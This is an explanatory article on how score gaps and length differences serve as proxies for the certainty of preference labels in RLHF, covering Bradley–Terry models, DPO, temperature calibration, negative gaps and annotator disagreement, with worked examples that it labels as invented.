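# Score gaps and length differences as proxies for the certainty of preference labels

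## Preference labels and what it means for one to be certain

A preference dataset consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the response somebody preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these pairs to train language models to give answers people like. The label usually doesn't record how sure the annotator was, so people who work with the data estimate it. One estimate is the gap between the two responses' scores from a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how much people will like a response. Where no scores exist, some practitioners use the difference in the responses' lengths. How good either proxy is depends on what "certain" means, and it can mean at least four things here.

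### From two summaries to a row in a dataset

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reproduces two pairs of summaries from a dataset that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020. The first pair summarizes a post by someone who is seeing a married man. One summary gives the man's age and ends with a plea for help. The other explains that he has separated from his wife but still lives with her, and that none of the writer's friends are supportive. All 22 annotators preferred the summary with the explanation. The second pair summarizes a question about a road trip across the United States, and the vote was 11 to 11.

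Now suppose that only one annotator had seen each pair. That is the normal situation: Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe single viewings as typical of large-scale RLHF. The two pairs would then enter the dataset like this:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The post about the married man | "I am dating a married man who is separated from his wife…" | "Dating a 37 year old married man who is still living…" |
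| The post about the road trip | "What's the best route for a road trip across the US?…" | "In my road trip across the US, should I…" |

For the road trip, the chosen and rejected responses could just as easily have been swapped, depending on which annotator labeled the pair. Nothing in the file distinguishes this row from the unanimous one. The label doesn't even vary between rows, since every row records that the chosen response beat the rejected one. An estimate of certainty therefore has to come from the texts themselves or from whatever the collectors logged while the annotator was deciding.

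### Reward models, the Bradley–Terry formula and DPO

To learn from rows like these, a model needs a link between the quality of two responses and the chance that a person prefers one of them. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y) and that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

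The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives a 50% probability that a person prefers A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, the score difference is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A.

Developers fit a reward model by making the labels in the dataset as likely as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. If a recipe scores 4 and a poem written for a different prompt scores 2, the scores don't show which is the better answer, but the gap between two recipes written for the same prompt is meaningful.

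Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to raise the reward of the model's responses while penalising any drift away from a reference model (normally the same model as it stood before preference training). That goal has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets the price of drifting. Solving for the reward gives

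r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π is the trained model's probability for the response and π_ref the reference model's. Both responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels when one subtracts. What is left, β times the log ratio, is the implicit reward, and DPO puts it where the reward model's score used to stand:

DPO loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β · log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) )

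If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected response by 5, the implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × 10 = 1. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this gap into a 73% chance that a person prefers the chosen response. So anyone who has a DPO-trained model and its reference model can compute a score gap without a separate reward model.

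### Four things "certain" can mean

**Preference strength** is how much better an annotator says the chosen response is. Some datasets record it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study in which 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries, used a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Each rating is one person's self-report at one moment, and Kaufmann and colleagues call such reports inherently noisy.

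**Annotator agreement** is the share of annotators who prefer the same response. It was 100% for the summaries about the married man and 50% for those about the road trip. According to Gooding and Mansoor, agreement across the Stiennon dataset was 72%, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. Among the researchers on that project, agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It rose to around 95% after they discussed the comparisons, which suggests that discussion can remove some disagreement but not all of it.

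**Repeatability** asks whether the same annotator makes the same choice a second time. Ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without sight of their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. For pairs on which they had originally called one response much better, the figure was 34 of 46 (74%); for "slightly better" it was 17 of 29 (59%). That is the order one would expect. But the groups are small, and by a rough calculation chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six. The more striking number may be the 74%, because it means that people failed to repeat even an emphatic preference in a quarter of cases. (The scale offered a tie, so not every failure was a reversal.)

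**Label correctness** is whether the label matches a trusted reference judgment, such as a fact-checker's. Measuring it is expensive because someone has to supply the reference. Without one, errors unrelated to annotators' confidence can go unnoticed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months. The corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of the examples.

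In Wu's own experiment, fifty people picked the better of two AI responses and then had to justify the choice. On some trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their pick. Participants missed 91% of 200 such swaps. One of them praised the "specific and accurate" information in a passage that called Lucifer a planet. An annotator's fluent defence of a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is right, or even that it reflects what the annotator chose.

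A label can easily be certain in one of these senses but not in another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Suppose ten annotators compare a two-page answer with a two-line one. Five want the detail and call the long answer much better, five are in a hurry and call the short one much better, and all ten make the same choice again a week later. Strength is at its maximum and repeatability is perfect, yet agreement is 50%, the lowest it can be. The label can't be correct or incorrect until somebody specifies which kind of user the answer is for. Researchers use the term diverging preferences for pairs like this, on which annotators prefer different responses and at least one of them does so more than slightly. In the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means a score difference of zero, the same as for two responses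 nobody can tell apart.

Annotators can also agree on a preference that is slight. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, nearly all annotators will choose the clean one, but hardly any will say it is much better. Annotators can also prefer a fluent but false answer strongly, unanimously and repeatedly.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem with repeatability. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give very stable labels, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". At least one of them is measuring something other than what the dataset's builders meant, but asking either annotator again would not reveal this.

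### What a single binary label can reveal

A label gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, which can be proved under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a collector shows two responses in random order, as A and B, and their true scores differ by d. Half the time A is the better response, and the annotator picks it with probability σ(d). The other half of the time B is better, and the annotator picks A with probability σ(−d). Those two probabilities add up to 1, so the overall chance of the label "A" is one half, whatever the value of d. The label therefore provides no information about the size of the gap, only about which response is better.

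Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, checked how closely human choices follow this pattern. This requires knowing the true gap, which preference data about text never provide, so Xing used data from a perception experiment by Tavares and colleagues. Its 25 participants made 31,854 comparisons between two rotated bars, each time choosing the bar closer to a target orientation. The experimenters set the angles, so every comparison had a known gap, from a tie up to three steps in either direction. They also recorded how long each choice took.

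Xing measured the information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The label carried 0.33 bits about the sign of the gap (which bar was closer) and 0.0001 bits, effectively none, about its size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars tied and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

Response time therefore provides several hundred times as much information about the size as the label does, but the label provides almost none. Identifying one of the four possible sizes, zero to three, takes at most two bits, and response time provides only 0.035. A single response time is weak evidence of the size, though an average of many could be stronger.

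The reliability of a label depends on who gave it as well as on the pair. The slope linking the gap to the log odds of a choice ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. Ignoring any bias toward one side, the most sensitive participant would choose correctly about 94% of the time at the smallest gap, compared with 79% for the least sensitive participant at the largest gap.

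All of this concerns rotated bars, not text. Xing points out this limitation and adds that response time depends on how difficult a comparison is, so it does not measure the gap cleanly. Response time also includes reading time, which increases with the length of the responses. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) nevertheless builds a training method on decision times, on the grounds that giving ratings or confidence scores takes effort from people and being timed does not. Among these studies, only Kaufmann and colleagues tested response time on text. They tried it as a signal of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of text preferences from 227 crowdworkers, and found that it was not useful there, even though they compared times only within each annotator's own work. They suspect the annotation form was the cause, because it also asked for strength ratings, category judgments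 and written justifications, which all added to the recorded time. This explanation is plausible but untested so far.

Collecting more labels per pair gives an estimate of the Bradley–Terry gap, but it is less clear what that estimate measures. If 75 of 100 annotators prefer A, for example, the estimate is the log odds, log 3, or about 1.1. In Xing's model, the log odds equal the true difference in value multiplied by the attention annotators give it, plus a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. An even split can therefore mean that the responses are about equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close", or that one contains a serious flaw few readers make the effort to find, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". The vote count is the same in both cases. The hidden flaw is the more worrying possibility when the answers are long, confident and technical, and collecting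 more votes from hurried readers does not rule it out.

### What people do with an estimate of certainty

An estimate of certainty has four main uses, and they call for different meanings of the word.

The bluntest way to handle uncertain pairs is to drop them. After its repeatability test, the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study discarded the ties and the "slightly better" judgments, keeping 291 clear preferences out of 821 judgments. This makes sense when the discarded labels are noise, but when people disagree about the discarded pairs, it removes one or both sides of the disagreement. Filtering out annotators rather than pairs can also have a large effect. Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

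Weighting keeps every pair in the training set but makes uncertain pairs contribute less to the loss. This requires a measure of certainty with a sensible scale, so that a pair gets half the weight only when about half is appropriate.

Ordering the pairs requires only a ranking. A developer may train on the clear pairs first and the doubtful ones later. Kaufmann and colleagues propose using the ranking itself as a training target, so that pairs with stronger preferences end up with larger score gaps. How well dropping, weighting and ordering work in training is a separate empirical question.

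The remaining use is to send doubtful pairs back for more annotation. Extra votes work well for correcting careless mistakes. If a pair divides annotators into two camps, extra votes will show the split but not settle it. If a pair has a hidden flaw, the money is better spent on one careful expert than on extra votes, because under Xing's lower bound, when the signal is weak, halving the annotators' attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to establish which response is better.

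## Computing the score gap

Ranking preference pairs by score gap takes five steps:

1. Choose a scorer, preferably a reward model that had no access to these pairs in training.
2. Score the chosen and the rejected response, each together with the prompt.
3. Subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score. The result is the signed score gap.
4. Divide the gap by a constant called the temperature, fitted on held-out labels, and apply the logistic function to get a probability.
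5. Rank the pairs by the gap or by the probability.

The scorer is usually a reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares two common kinds. Both are language models with an extra layer that turns the internal representation of the end of the response into a number. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from comparisons, so its gaps should behave like log odds. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating an annotator would give the response on its own, for instance from 0 to 4, so its gaps are in rating points. Usable scores can also come from an LLM judge that rates each response out of ten, or from the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model.

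In this invented example, five annotators voted on each of six pairs. The last column shows the number of votes for the chosen response.

| Pair | Chosen score | Rejected score | Signed gap | Probability (T = 1) | Probability (T = 2) | Tokens, chosen / rejected | Votes for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 95% | 81% | 180 / 170 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 55% | 52% | 150 / 145 | 3 of 5 |
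| C | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 18% | 32% | 90 / 310 | 4 of 5 |
| D | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 86% | 71% | 420 / 120 | 3 of 5 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 60 / 62 | 5 of 5 |
| F | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 75% | 63% | 260 / 200 | 4 of 5 |

For pair A, the gap is 3.1 − 0.2 = 2.9, and 1 / (1 + e^(−2.9)) is 0.95. A real dataset would rarely include the votes. The token counts matter only for the length-based proxy.

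### Fitting the temperature

With a temperature T, the formula for the probability becomes

P(chosen preferred) = σ(gap / T)

A temperature above 1 moves every probability toward 50%, and one below 1 moves it toward 0% or 100%. This correction is useful because a reward model that usually scores the better response higher can still produce gaps too large or too small to be accurate log odds.

A developer fits T by minimizing the average of −log σ(gap / T) over labelled pairs that were not used to train the scorer. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, did this with 11,026 pairs and tested the resulting probabilities on 11,535 others, with no prompt appearing in both sets. Their ordinary Bradley–Terry model had an average loss of 0.514 on the test pairs. Assigning 50% to every pair would give 0.693, so the probabilities were informative but far from perfect.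 The model's scores agreed with the label on 73.6% of pairs.

The temperature that best fits the thirty votes in the invented table is about 1.9, close to the T = 2 column. Without pair C, it drops to just above 1. A single pair with a large gap in the wrong direction therefore nearly doubles the temperature, which makes the other five pairs look less certain. That would be undesirable if C's label were simply a mistake.

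Signed gaps are important for this step because, without the signs, every pair counts as a success for the scorer. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the "fitted" probabilities all approach 100%.

Dividing all the gaps by the same positive number doesn't change their order, as *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes for a related kind of reward model. The temperature is therefore unnecessary if only a ranking is needed. It matters when the probability itself is used, as in weighting or in a rule such as "drop everything below 60%". In the table, that rule keeps pair E at T = 1 and drops it at T = 2.

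A temperature fitted on one kind of data may be wrong for another. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which is about models that choose among fixed options, reports that temperatures from a separate calibration set did not always transfer to the benchmark of interest. The developers replaced any fitted temperature below 1 with 1, so that calibration could never make a prediction more confident. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a separate temperature for each group of annotators' values. Separate temperatures do change how pairs rank by certainty. A gap of 2 at a temperature of 4 gives 62%, while a gap of 1 at a temperature of 1 gives 73%.

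The meaning of the probability depends on the labels used for fitting. If each label comes from a single annotator, a well-calibrated 75% means that about three in four annotators from the same pool would choose the same response. The probability therefore estimates annotator agreement, and it estimates label correctness only if the held-out labels come from a trusted reference.

### Comparing gaps from two scorers

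A gap of 2 from one reward model can indicate less certainty than a gap of 1 from another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and related systems on bias, safety and ethics. They declined to compare average gaps across models because each model defines its own scale. Instead, they compared measures such as accuracy, which stay the same if all of a model's scores are multiplied by ten.

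Bradley–Terry training fits score gaps as log odds, but Lin and colleagues' experiments suggest that it fixes their scale only loosely. They trained copies of a small language model on the same 99,926 pairs, using ordinary labels for some copies and softened labels for others. The softened labels set a target probability between 90% and 100% for the chosen response. When they shuffled these targets among pairs from the same source, the average absolute gap was 18% smaller than with ordinary labels, but accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Two reward models can therefore pick the preferred response about equally well and still produce gaps of different sizes.

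Normalizing the scores can help, but the method has to suit the data. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among several candidate answers, subtracts the average score for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation. For a preference pair with one score per response, this would erase the size of the gap, because the normalized gap is always √2, or about 1.41, in one direction or the other. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each model's scores so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This preserves the order of the gaps, but the two most extreme responses determine the scale for all the others. For preference pairs, it is better to fit a temperature for each scorer on the same held-out labels and compare the resulting probabilities. Without such labels, one can compare the pairs' ranks.

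Even a scorer with perfect accuracy can rank pairs badly by their score gaps. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so any transformation that preserves the order will do, even if it distorts the probabilities. This is reasonable if the aim is to select the best response, but ranking pairs by their gaps also requires the gaps to be in the right order. Suppose the true scores are 0 and 1 in one pair and 4 and 6 in another, giving gaps of 1 and 2. A reward model that outputs the square roots of these scores still orders all four responses correctly, but its gaps are 1 and 0.45, so the pair with the weaker preference now ranks higher.

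### Ties and coarse ratings

A reward model's scores usually have enough decimal places to make exact ties rare, but ratings from an LLM judge are much coarser. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, on a scale from 1 to 10, and *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 17% of the dataset's pairs are rated equally. In a sample of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about 1,700 would therefore have a gap of zero. If a developer dropped the 1,000 least certain pairs, the order of the file or the sorting software would determine which of the 1,700 tied pairs were removed.

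On a five-point scale in whole numbers, an absolute gap can take only five values, from 0 to 4, so the dataset falls into five blocks of tied pairs, and the order within each block is arbitrary. Tied pairs should therefore get the same rank, and all pairs in a block should be treated alike. A second scorer can break the ties, but the order within a block then reflects only that scorer.

People can prefer one response even when they rate both the same. HelpSteer2-Preference is a good test of this because the same annotators rated each response on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, then compared the two directly. In the comparison, they chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, with no option for a tie between two valid responses. Three to five annotators worked on most pairs. Among pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating,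 45.5% showed a consistent preference for one response. Conversely, 7.4% of pairs had a rating difference of at least one point but no overall preference, probably because the annotators' choices cancelled out.

The correlation between rating differences and direct preferences was 0.90, but pairs with very different ratings can account for much of a correlation this high. A practitioner looking for doubtful pairs needs the ratings to be informative when they differ by zero or one, where they are less informative. The correlation is probably also inflated, because the annotators had just given their ratings when they made the comparison, and the researchers had already removed the 10% of tasks with the most scattered preferences.

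In early experiments, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences to train Bradley–Terry models and found the results "comparatively lackluster". They attribute this to a difference in expectations between people who rate responses one at a time and people who compare them. Someone may give two answers a 3 and still clearly prefer one. A Bradley–Terry reward model also scores each response separately, but it learned to do so from comparisons, so the objection applies less to its scores.

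### Negative gaps and what the absolute value hides

In pair C, the rejected response has the higher score. Either the label is wrong, the scorer is wrong, or the annotators have different preferences and neither is wrong. The gap alone doesn't show which is true, and researchers tend to interpret it according to whether they trust the labels or the scorer. Ghazaryan and Dönmez, who use reference labels from established datasets, treat negative gaps as errors by the reward model. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) suggest in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* that negative gaps come from noise or anomalies in the dataset.

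The second reading can't fully explain the negative gaps. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive gap. Three of the models that Qin and colleagues tested had accuracies between 59% and 72% on HH, a set of human preferences collected by the AI company Anthropic, so between 28% and 41% of their gaps had the wrong sign. Some of those pairs were surely mislabeled, but it would be surprising if the models had made no mistakes.

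Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that 90% of the labels are correct, that the scorer is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Then the label is wrong and the scorer right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of pairs, and the label is right and the scorer wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. So when the two disagree, the label is wrong only 31% of the time, and flipping every label with a negative gap would introduce more errors than it fixed. In a disagreement, the scorer is more likely to be right as the gap grows, provided that larger gaps are more reliable.

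Large negative gaps also seem unusual. On Lin and colleagues' test pairs, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model contradicted 26% of the labels, but those pairs accounted for only 14% of the total size of the gaps. The average gap was therefore a little under half as large where the score contradicted the label as where it agreed. Most contradictions have small gaps, so a large one is worth checking.

Taking the absolute value throws this warning away. These are the three rankings of the invented pairs, from most to least certain:

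| Ranked by | Order |
|---|---|
| Signed gap | A, D, F, E, B, C |
| Absolute gap | A, D, C, F, E, B |
| Votes | A and E tied; C and F tied; B and D tied |

Ranking by the absolute gap moves C from last place to third. A developer who trained only on the top half of that ranking would include C as a clear example of a good label, although the scorer's estimate of the chance that a person would agree with the label is 18%.

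Neither ranking follows the votes closely. In twelve of the fifteen possible comparisons between two pairs, one label has more votes than the other. Guessing would get six of these twelve right on average, and each ranking gets seven, though the two rankings make different errors. The signed ranking puts C below B, even though C's label has more support. The absolute ranking orders B and C correctly but puts C above E, whose label was unanimous.

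Five votes are a coarse measure, so these mismatches are not all evidence of scorer error. At T = 1, the scorer's probability for pair D is 86%, which would still produce three votes or fewer about 15% of the time. Pair E's 62% would produce a unanimous vote about 9% of the time, so neither result is surprising. For pair C, however, a probability of 18% would produce four or more votes for the label only about once in 200 tries. The scorer is almost certainly wrong about what these annotators like in that pair, and the signed gap shows the error.

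The absolute gap is useful before anyone has annotated a pair, because it measures how far apart the two responses' scores are and doesn't require a label. Once a label exists, the sign is worth keeping.

### When the scorer made the label, or learned from it

Everything so far has assumed that the scores and the label are independent. They often aren't.

Nath and colleagues explain that datasets like UltraFeedback have no explicit human preference labels, only preferences inferred from the ratings of models such as GPT-4. If the higher-rated response becomes the chosen one, the signed gap between those ratings can never be negative, so checking whether the scorer agrees with the labels would give a perfect but uninformative result. The gap still measures how far apart GPT-4 rated the two responses, which may be useful, but it can't estimate an annotator's certainty because there was no annotator.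 Fitting a temperature T to such labels fails, as it does with absolute gaps, because no pair has a negative gap and the best T is therefore zero.

The other kind of circularity, which is harder to notice, arises when the pair was in the scorer's training set. Training has then already pushed the pair's gap upward, whether or not the label was right. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), so the upward push is strongest for negative gaps, which are the ones that might have exposed a wrong label. This magnitude would be 0.82 for pair C and 0.05 for pair A.

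Scoring each pair with a model that never trained on it avoids inflated gaps. One can split the dataset into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every pair has a score. Lin and colleagues used such "out-of-fold" probabilities to construct their softened targets. Pairs that share a prompt should go into the same part, because a model that has learned which answer won for a prompt has an advantage in scoring similar answers to that prompt. Anyone using a ready-made reward model should check its list of training data. Lin and colleagues' own models, for example, trained on a mixture that included UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, so their gaps on those training pairs would be inflated.

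### Averaging over several reward models

A single reward model's gap also depends on chance factors in training, such as the order of the data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed an early remedy in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs from Anthropic's dataset, each in a different random order, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten signed gaps for every pair. They call the mean "preference strength", which can mislead readers because no annotator reported how strong the preference was.

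Their examples show what the numbers look like in practice:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | A question about the kind of running | A question about the kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
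| A singer's home address | A refusal | An address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The label in the first row looks like a plain mistake. In the second row, there seems to be little reason to prefer either response.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean gap, even though all ten models had trained on those pairs and training inflates the gap. To check what the mean gap measures, the researchers sorted validation pairs by mean gap, divided them into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 to choose between the responses in each pair. Its choice matched the original label for 95.6% of the pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the lowest. The signed mean therefore separates labels that GPT-4 would endorse from those it would reverse, with agreement close to chance near zero. But GPT-4 is also a language model and may share some of the reward models' preferences, so the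 result is weaker evidence about what people would choose.

The standard deviation was smallest for pairs in the middle of the ranking and rose toward both ends, which the researchers took to mean that models find it difficult to agree on very strong preferences and serious errors. Scale could explain at least part of this pattern. If one model's gaps are all 20% larger than another's, the two will differ by 0.2 on a gap of 1 and by 2 on a gap of 10, even though they agree completely about which pairs are clear. In the examples, the standard deviation is 13% of the mean for the test question and 11% for the address, but about eighty times the mean for the running routine, where the models could easily disagree about the winner. One sensible way to interpret the spread is therefore to count the standard deviations between the mean and zero.

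*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, applies the logistic function to the mean gap and uses the result as a soft label for training a new reward model. The study-advice pair would get a target of σ(−5.86), or 0.3%, which effectively reverses the label. The reversal seems right for that pair. But the ten models differ only in the order of their training data. If the dataset had led all of them to score long answers too highly, they would all give the wrong response the higher score. The standard deviation would be small, suggesting high certainty, and the method would reverse a correct label.

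## How well the score gap predicts human agreement

Of the four meanings of certainty, annotator agreement is the one with the best theoretical link to the score gap. Suppose many people compare two responses, and a share p of them prefer A. If a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A higher than B by g, its average loss over all those votes is

−p · ln σ(g) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this loss with respect to g is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(g) = p. Solving for the gap gives

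g = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The score gap should therefore be 0 for a pair on which people split evenly, 0.41 for one on which 60% prefer A, and 2.20 for one on which 90% do. If a reward model's gaps followed this relationship on every pair, ranking pairs by absolute gap would give the same order as ranking them by agreement.

Training data rarely includes more than one vote on a pair, though, so a reward model has to infer p from votes on similar pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if any scores reproduce the true share for every pair, the scores that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss over the whole population do too. If no such scores exist, training converges on the closest approximation the formula allows. In their synthetic data, after 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an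 average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 points when they didn't.

### Training on majority votes

Many developers collect several votes per pair and train on the majority's choice. This changes what the gap means, because a majority is more predictable than an individual. If 60% of people prefer A, the chance that at least three of five random annotators choose A is

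10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68.3%

The reward model then learns the log odds of 68.3%, which are 0.77, instead of the log odds of 60%.

| Share of people who prefer A | Gap learned from individual votes | Chance that a majority of five prefers A | Gap learned from majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 89.6% | 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99.1% | 4.75 |

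Someone who read the 4.75 in the last row as an individual's log odds would expect about one person in a hundred to dissent, but ten would. The inflation doesn't change the order of the pairs, and it is fairly even, between 1.9 and 2.2 times, so a temperature of about 2 removes most of it. The developer has to fit that temperature on individual votes, because the inflated probabilities are correct for majorities and a temperature fitted on majority votes would stay at 1.

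### Evidence that larger gaps are more reliable

In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-14B choose between the two responses in each of about 80,000 preference pairs. They measured its confidence as the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of answering "A" and "B", which plays the same role as an absolute score gap. Accuracy rose sharply with this difference, and wrong choices were concentrated where it was small.

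They then used the margin to decide which pairs the judge should reconsider. On three benchmarks, their trained judge averaged 76.8% when it answered at once and 82.9% when it always wrote out a reconsideration first. When it reconsidered only pairs with a margin below 5, it reached 81.1%, about 70% of the possible gain, so a small margin is evidently a good sign that the judge may be wrong. A margin of 5 means odds of 148 to 1, so a pair could fall below this threshold even when the judge strongly favored one response.

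This is weaker evidence about agreement than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy against a single label per pair. If that label always matches the majority's choice, a judge could be right every time on both unanimous pairs and pairs that divide people 60 to 40. We couldn't then use its accuracy to tell the two kinds of pairs apart.

Pukdee and colleagues explain the link between larger gaps and higher accuracy by noting that an estimated gap has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap. They tested this on synthetic data by spreading out the true scores without changing their order, so that the closest responses were further apart. Models trained on the spread-out scores ranked more pairs correctly, especially when training data were scarce, and the advantage was largest on the pairs that had originally been closest. Again, they measured whether the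 model found the better response, not how many people would agree with it.

Ties in human votes also provide some evidence. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models. For each pair of models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee calculated how far the winner's share of those votes was from 50%. Pairs with larger margins tended to have a smaller share of ties, with a correlation of −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among pairs with margins of at most 10 percentage points.

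People call more ties when two models are closely matched, as one would hope. But Lee's margins come from human votes between whole models, not from a reward model's scores on individual pairs, and the two can differ. If one model wins every coding question unanimously and the other wins every poem unanimously, their overall margin may be zero even though the annotators never disagreed. Ties also differ from disagreements, since four people who all judge two answers equally good agree with one another.

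### Pairs on which people really disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) test the proxy most directly in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose public versions had contained only the combined labels.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Annotators either called a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated each response on its own, on a scale of 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these ratings into preferences by counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as a significant preference. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that HelpSteer2's builders had filtered out.

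By the earlier definition, which requires at least one preference to be more than slight, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Disagreement was also widespread by the usual statistical measure, Cohen's kappa, which was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

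Some of these pairs must have ended up in the diverging group by chance. If 80% of people prefer a response, four random annotators will include at least one who doesn't about 59% of the time. Requiring at least one strong preference screens out some of these cases. The smaller group, which has strong preferences on both sides, is less affected by chance.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

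| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two styles of hot pot, as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
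| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one of which brings in the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | Asked how to discipline a pet physically, one response objects and the other gives methods | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over capability | Given a garbled sum, one response says it can't be evaluated and the other guesses at the meaning | 4% | 4% |
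| Complying or refusing | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A number theory question that one response answers with the Sieve of Eratosthenes | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements reflect differences in taste or in how people understood the request. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of them. Errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, which are the ones a more careful annotator might resolve.

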